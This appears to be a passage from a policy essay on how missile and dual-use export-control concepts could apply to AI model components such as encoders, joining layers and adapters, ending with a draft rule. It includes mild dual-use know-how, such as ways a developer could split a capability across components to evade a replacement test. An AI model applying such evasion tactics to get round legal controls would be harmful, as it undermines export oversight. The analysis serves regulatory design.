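*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes the "intrusion software" entries that Wassenaar members added to their dual-use list in 2013 as the closest precedent for a multilateral control on a category of software. Those entries cover the systems that create, deliver and command intrusion software rather than the software itself, so they resemble the controls on what joins missile parts together. The intrusion software controls have not worked especially well. The Atlantic Council notes that some countries never joined the regime, others enforced the controls loosely,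 and spyware vendors moved when one country tightened its rules.

### The concepts in one table

The rules for AI models below go further than these comparisons. They are inferences from how the concepts work for hardware, and no government has adopted them.

A rule on components has to refer to a finished model. Suppose a government's export-control list covers any model that finds at least 50% of the air-defence sites in an official set of satellite images. A company that monitors crops has published an encoder for satellite images, and another company has published a general language model. A third developer trains a layer to connect the two, using labelled pictures of air-defence sites.

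| Concept | Rule for models | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete subsystem | A strong component is listed in its own right | A very capable language model released without its encoder | Ordinary components that are dangerous only together |
| Narrow phrase, "specially designed" in the MTCR's sense | A component is controlled if it has no use outside a listed model | A joining layer that fits only one listed model | The same layer if it also fits an unlisted model |
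| Wide phrase, "usable in" | A component is controlled if it would work in a listed model | The air-defence layer | Very little, but it would also cover most harmless components |
| Release through civil use | A component is free if an unlisted product uses an equivalent one | Nothing, since this rule only exempts | A sensitive component that its developer puts in a minor civil product |
| Inseparability | A release is controlled if users can extract or copy a listed component | Almost every open release with a listed component | Models that users reach only through the developer's computers |
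| Value share | A release is exempt if its controlled content is below a set share | Releases that consist mainly of controlled weights | Joining layers and adapters |
| Kit | Components released to work together count as the finished model | An encoder, language model and joining layer posted together | The same three from unconnected developers |
| Joint | Whatever connects the components is controlled | The air-defence layer | A layer that users can train themselves |
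| End-use control | A developer who knows of a covered use needs a licence | Private transfers and hosted access | Anonymous downloads |

### Subsystems and linking phrases

A government could list language models by one test and encoders by another, much as the MTCR Annex uses different measures for motors and guidance sets. This approach best suits the base language model, which provides much of the system's capability and costs the most to replace. But in the example, the crop encoder and the general language model would both fall below any sensible limit, and the joining layer has no performance of its own to measure. Individual experts are like small rocket motors in a cluster, since each may fall below the limit while a router combines many of them.

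The MTCR's "specially designed" would cover a joining layer only if the layer had no use outside a listed model. A layer's weights match one encoder's output and one language model's input, so it is usually useless with any other pair. But developers publish many modified versions of the same language model, and a layer trained for one may well work with another. If only one of those versions is part of a listed model, the layer has a second use and is not specially designed. "Designed or modified" would still cover the layer, and "usable in" would also cover the crop encoder, the language model and probably the software that loads them.

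The "required" test that Brockmann describes, and the American "peculiarly responsible" test, suggest something more precise. With software, an official can replace a component and run the model again:

contribution = score with the component − score with an ordinary replacement

Suppose the assembled model finds 68% of the air-defence sites, but only 35% with a joining layer trained on ordinary satellite pictures. The special layer adds 33 percentage points and takes the model over the 50% limit. If the developer replaces the crop encoder with another open encoder and retrains the layer, the score drops only to 66%. The crop encoder adds just 2 points, so there is no good reason to control it. The same kind of comparison on a rocket would be slow and expensive.

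A developer could defeat this test by training two components on the same pictures. Suppose an adapter and a joining layer both carry what the model learned about air defences. If either one is removed, the model still scores 60%, but if both are removed, it scores 35%. Tested one at a time, neither component takes the model over the limit, so officials would have to test the developer's new components as a group.

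### Civil use and copying

A release based on civil use would exempt from control the encoders already found in ordinary photo-search or crop-monitoring products. The American version requires an equivalent form, but its definition of form for software does not mention weights. If weights count as form, even a harmless fine-tuned copy of such an encoder would probably fail the test. If only the network's design counts, a copy trained to find air defences would meet the form requirement, and only comparing its performance could exclude it.

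The bigger problem is that a developer can easily create a civil use for a component. A manufacturer needs a factory and some customers to put a military radiator into a fire truck, but a developer might be able to put a joining layer into a free app in an afternoon. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). The existence of a civil product would therefore prove very little, and a rule for AI models would need evidence of independent use.

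The MTCR's exception for items that a buyer can't separate, remove or duplicate would almost never apply to open weights. A developer can merge an adapter into a language model so that it no longer exists as a separate file. But if the original language model is public, anyone can subtract its weights from the merged ones and recover the difference:

change made by the adapter = merged weights − original weights

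Hosted models are harder to copy, but Khlaaf and colleagues describe attacks that train a new model on another model's outputs, without access to its weights. The rule would therefore treat nearly every open release that contains a listed component as listed. That seems right for a dangerous component, but it means the exception would hardly ever apply.

### The joining layer's share of a model

Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the sizes of the main components of an open model that accepts images. In the largest version, the vision encoder has 417 million parameters and the language model has about 27 billion. The joining layer is a single table of weights. According to the model's published configuration, the encoder produces vectors of 1,152 numbers and the language model takes vectors of 5,376, so:

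joining layer = 1,152 × 5,376 ≈ 6.2 million parameters

| Component of Gemma 3 27B | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 27,016 million | 98.5% |
| Vision encoder | 417 million | 1.5% |
| Joining layer | 6.2 million | 0.02% |

Without the joining layer, the language model can still answer written questions, but it can't process images because it receives nothing from the encoder. The layer completes the system but makes up only about one part in 4,400 of it. It would be exempt under the usual American de minimis limit of 25%, which is more than a thousand times its share, and even under the 0.1% limit in China's suspended rare-earth rule.

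Larger models make the problem worse. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open model released in July 2026 that also accepts images, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). A joining layer ten times the size of Gemma's would be about 0.002% of that total. Measuring training computation instead of parameters doesn't help, because training a joining layer can take a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the language model.

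The principal element note in the EU list would work somewhat better, because it also takes know-how into account. The air-defence layer might qualify as the principal element because of the labelled pictures used to train it, while a layer with the same number of parameters trained on holiday photographs would not.

### Kits, joints and the cost of joining

A developer who posts an encoder, a language model, a joining layer and a script that loads them has released something very much like a complete kit. It is reasonable to treat the set as the finished model, and officials could run it. They would have more trouble if the joining layer were missing. Following the Supreme Court's approach to gun kits in *VanDerStok*, they would then consider the time, skill and equipment needed to complete the model.

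Building an image model from existing components can be cheap. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) joined an existing vision encoder to Qwen3, an open language model from Alibaba, on a training budget of $16,000. The 8-billion-parameter version beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Alibaba's own image model of similar size, on 18 of 27 benchmarks. The budget is based on a price of 60 cents an hour for an Nvidia A100 processor, which implies about 27,000 processor hours. At $2 an hour, the same work would cost around $53,000.

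That figure covers more than the joining layer, because the developers trained the layer alone on 558,000 image-text pairs and then trained the whole model on 85 million more. It excludes what others had spent on the encoder and language model. The result is still strong evidence that a modest laboratory can turn open components into a competitive image model, but weaker evidence about a specialised use such as finding air defences, for which the right pictures might be much harder to get than the processors.

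Experts can be even easier to combine. *FlexOlmo* (2025), led by the Allen Institute for AI, trained experts separately on private data sets, then joined them to a public model through a router without further joint training. The combined model had an average relative improvement of 41% over the public one across 31 tasks. The experts had to follow a common design from the start, so this method would not join two arbitrary models.

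A control on generic joining layers would therefore delay very few people. A control could be more effective if the layer contains scarce knowledge, as the air-defence layer does. The labelled pictures would then need protection at least as much as the layer, because anyone who has them can train another layer. Controlling only the layer would repeat the mistake of controlling missile integration software but not the know-how for writing it.

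### End-use controls

An end-use control can work when the developer has a customer. A laboratory that sends the air-defence layer to a named company can ask who the users are and refuse an order. It can also watch for suspicious requests when people use a model hosted on its own computers. A rule that covers only components would miss this kind of use, which matters because, according to Just Security, a foreign adversary may not need the weights if a public website or programming interface will already produce controlled technical information.

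With an open download, the developer may never learn who the users are. It can learn little from a user's email address, and the user can pass the file to someone else. Sellers of ordinary pumps at least know where they sent the pumps.

### Five objections

Any number of people can copy a file of weights without depriving anyone else of it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a similar concern that diffuse, fast-changing software is harder to monitor than nuclear material. A single leak can be enough to defeat access controls, and *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) cites a model that spread over file-sharing networks as a case where they failed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls the MTCR's guidance on intangible transfers brief and often ineffective, so the missile regime is not a very useful precedent for controlling weights.

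Because files are easy to copy, quantity limits don't work for them, and nobody can count returned copies as an exporter counts returned memory chips. A review before the first release can still work, because only the developer has the file then. A user also needs hardware to run the weights. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* relies on this when it treats unmonitored chips and capable weights as two things that someone automating forbidden research would need together. For a small image model, however, the hardware may be a single ordinary processor, so control depends almost entirely on the review before release.

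Publication also makes end-use undertakings ineffective, because someone must sign an undertaking and someone must check it, and the downloaders of an open model are mostly unknown. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes AI counterparts to export undertakings, including use restrictions in licences, attestations about deployment and checks on provenance. These could deter companies that worry about lawsuits, but would do little to deter a foreign army.

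A partial answer to the objection is to have the developer give the undertaking, for example by promising to test a component or to withhold the data behind it. The developer could also limit access to named researchers, but the component would then no longer be open. For a fully open release, the objection seems correct, and a rule would do better to drop end-use promises than to treat a ticked box as one.

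Critics can also object that most components have many harmless uses. The crop encoder that helps farmers can also help an army look for radars. War on the Rocks describes the same problem in biotechnology, where one fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. AI researchers faced it before large language models were common. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Trade Controls* (2020), from the Strategic Trade Research Institute and the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland, reports that some experts thought controls on general-purpose AI software would be ineffective, while software for a specific application would be easier to track. The United States had taken this narrower approach in January 2020 by requiring a licence for certain software for analysing geospatial images.

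The replacement test resolves much of this objection because it excludes components that any ordinary alternative could replace. It fails for a general model that has acquired a sensitive ability nobody intended. The developer's drawings and marketing plans would not show such a purpose, so officials would have to test the whole model. A control would also restrict many harmless uses along with the dangerous one.

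If open substitutes already exist, a control mainly hurts the developers who obey it. The American restriction on Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave competitors a selling point. Lawfare reports that the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". When American officials control an emerging technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, they must weigh the technology's development abroad, the control's effect on its development at home and whether the control would limit its spread. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), a student law note, applies these factors and concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective and that any future ones should be narrow.

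But an open model of the same general kind is not always a substitute. British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent weaknesses in a browser component. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never achieved the most serious result, which was to run code of its own choosing, while the most capable closed models averaged 20 of the 41. The useful comparison is between a component and the best open alternative for the same job. Such gaps close, so a control needs an end date. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, concludes from an economic model that controls which raise the cost of a capability gain only limited time, and that governments should use that time to protect the other inputs that turn the capability into harm. In the air-defence example, those inputs might be recent satellite images or the missiles themselves.

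The most serious objection is that capability has no agreed measure comparable to range and payload. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* states that nobody can currently put an upper bound on what an AI system can do. An engineer can calculate a rocket's limits from its mass and propellant, but a model's test score shows only what the testers got it to do, and better prompts or a little more training might raise that score.

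Evaluation practice also falls well short of what a rule would need. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation approaches suited to open weights and reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Even the government tests of Kimi K3 are open to dispute. The model's overall cyber score of 32% comes from one benchmark and has a wide margin of error. On a simulated company network with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average but completed all 32 in one attempt out of ten. A rule based on the average could give the opposite result from one based on the best attempt.

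Range and payload can also be disputed, as the American reinterpretation for large drones shows. A rule can require approval for a component that scores above a limit on a test, but it can't treat a lower score as proof that the component is safe. Such a rule is workable for clear cases but leaves unclear ones uncontrolled. There may be many unclear cases, because testers can't try every combination of components. Just ten encoders, ten language models and five adapters can be combined in 500 ways.

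### A draft rule

The following draft keeps the concepts that survive these objections. The figures are illustrative.

1. The authority publishes a short list of dangerous capabilities, with a test and a limit for each. It also names a set of open reference components and reviews all of these every year.
2. A developer who knows or has grounds to suspect that a new model component could contribute to a listed capability must test it before publication. The test combines it with the reference components and allows up to $50,000 of further training on open data.
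3. The developer needs approval to publish the component if the assembled model exceeds the limit and would not do so with the best open replacement, given the same further training.
4. Components that one developer releases within a year, or that several developers release under an agreement, count as one component for clauses 2 and 3.
5. Training data counts as a model component. No exemption depends on a component's share of parameters, training computation or price.
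6. The need for approval ends when an open replacement takes the assembled model over the limit.

The "grounds to suspect" wording in clause 2 comes from the EU's end-use control and is meant to spare the many developers whose work has nothing to do with a listed capability. The allowance for further training follows the MTCR's practice of judging a missile by what it could do, regardless of what its maker advertises. In the United States, the rule would also need an exception to the EAR's exemption for published material, like the existing exception for files for making guns.

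Consider two releases, each assembled into a model the size of Gemma 3, with a limit of 50% on the air-defence test. In one, the crop-monitoring company publishes its encoder with a joining layer trained on pictures of fields. In the other, the third developer publishes the air-defence layer alone and keeps the labelled pictures. All the scores are invented:

| | Crop-monitoring release | Air-defence release |
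|---|---|---|
| New parameters | 423 million | 6.2 million |
| Share of the assembled model | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| Best score with reference components | 38% | 68% |
| Score with the best open replacement | 36% | 35% |
| Approval needed? | No | Yes |

The smaller release needs approval and the larger one does not, a result that a share-based rule could not produce. The draft also partly addresses the problem of unconnected developers. Whoever publishes the last piece has to test it with the pieces that are already open, so the third developer can't avoid the test on the grounds that other people released the encoder and the language model.

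If a laboratory in another country publishes a similar layer that scores 64%, clause 6 would then allow the third developer to publish, because withholding its layer would no longer keep the capability from anyone. A developer who posts anonymously would avoid the rules entirely.

The draft would also do little against a government with its own satellites and analysts. Such a government could label its own pictures and train its own joining layer on the open components, perhaps for less than the $50,000 in clause 2. The draft could be a heavier burden on a university group working on satellite images, which might have to pay for a test that costs more than its project. The authority could run the test itself, but it would need the staff and processors to do so quickly.
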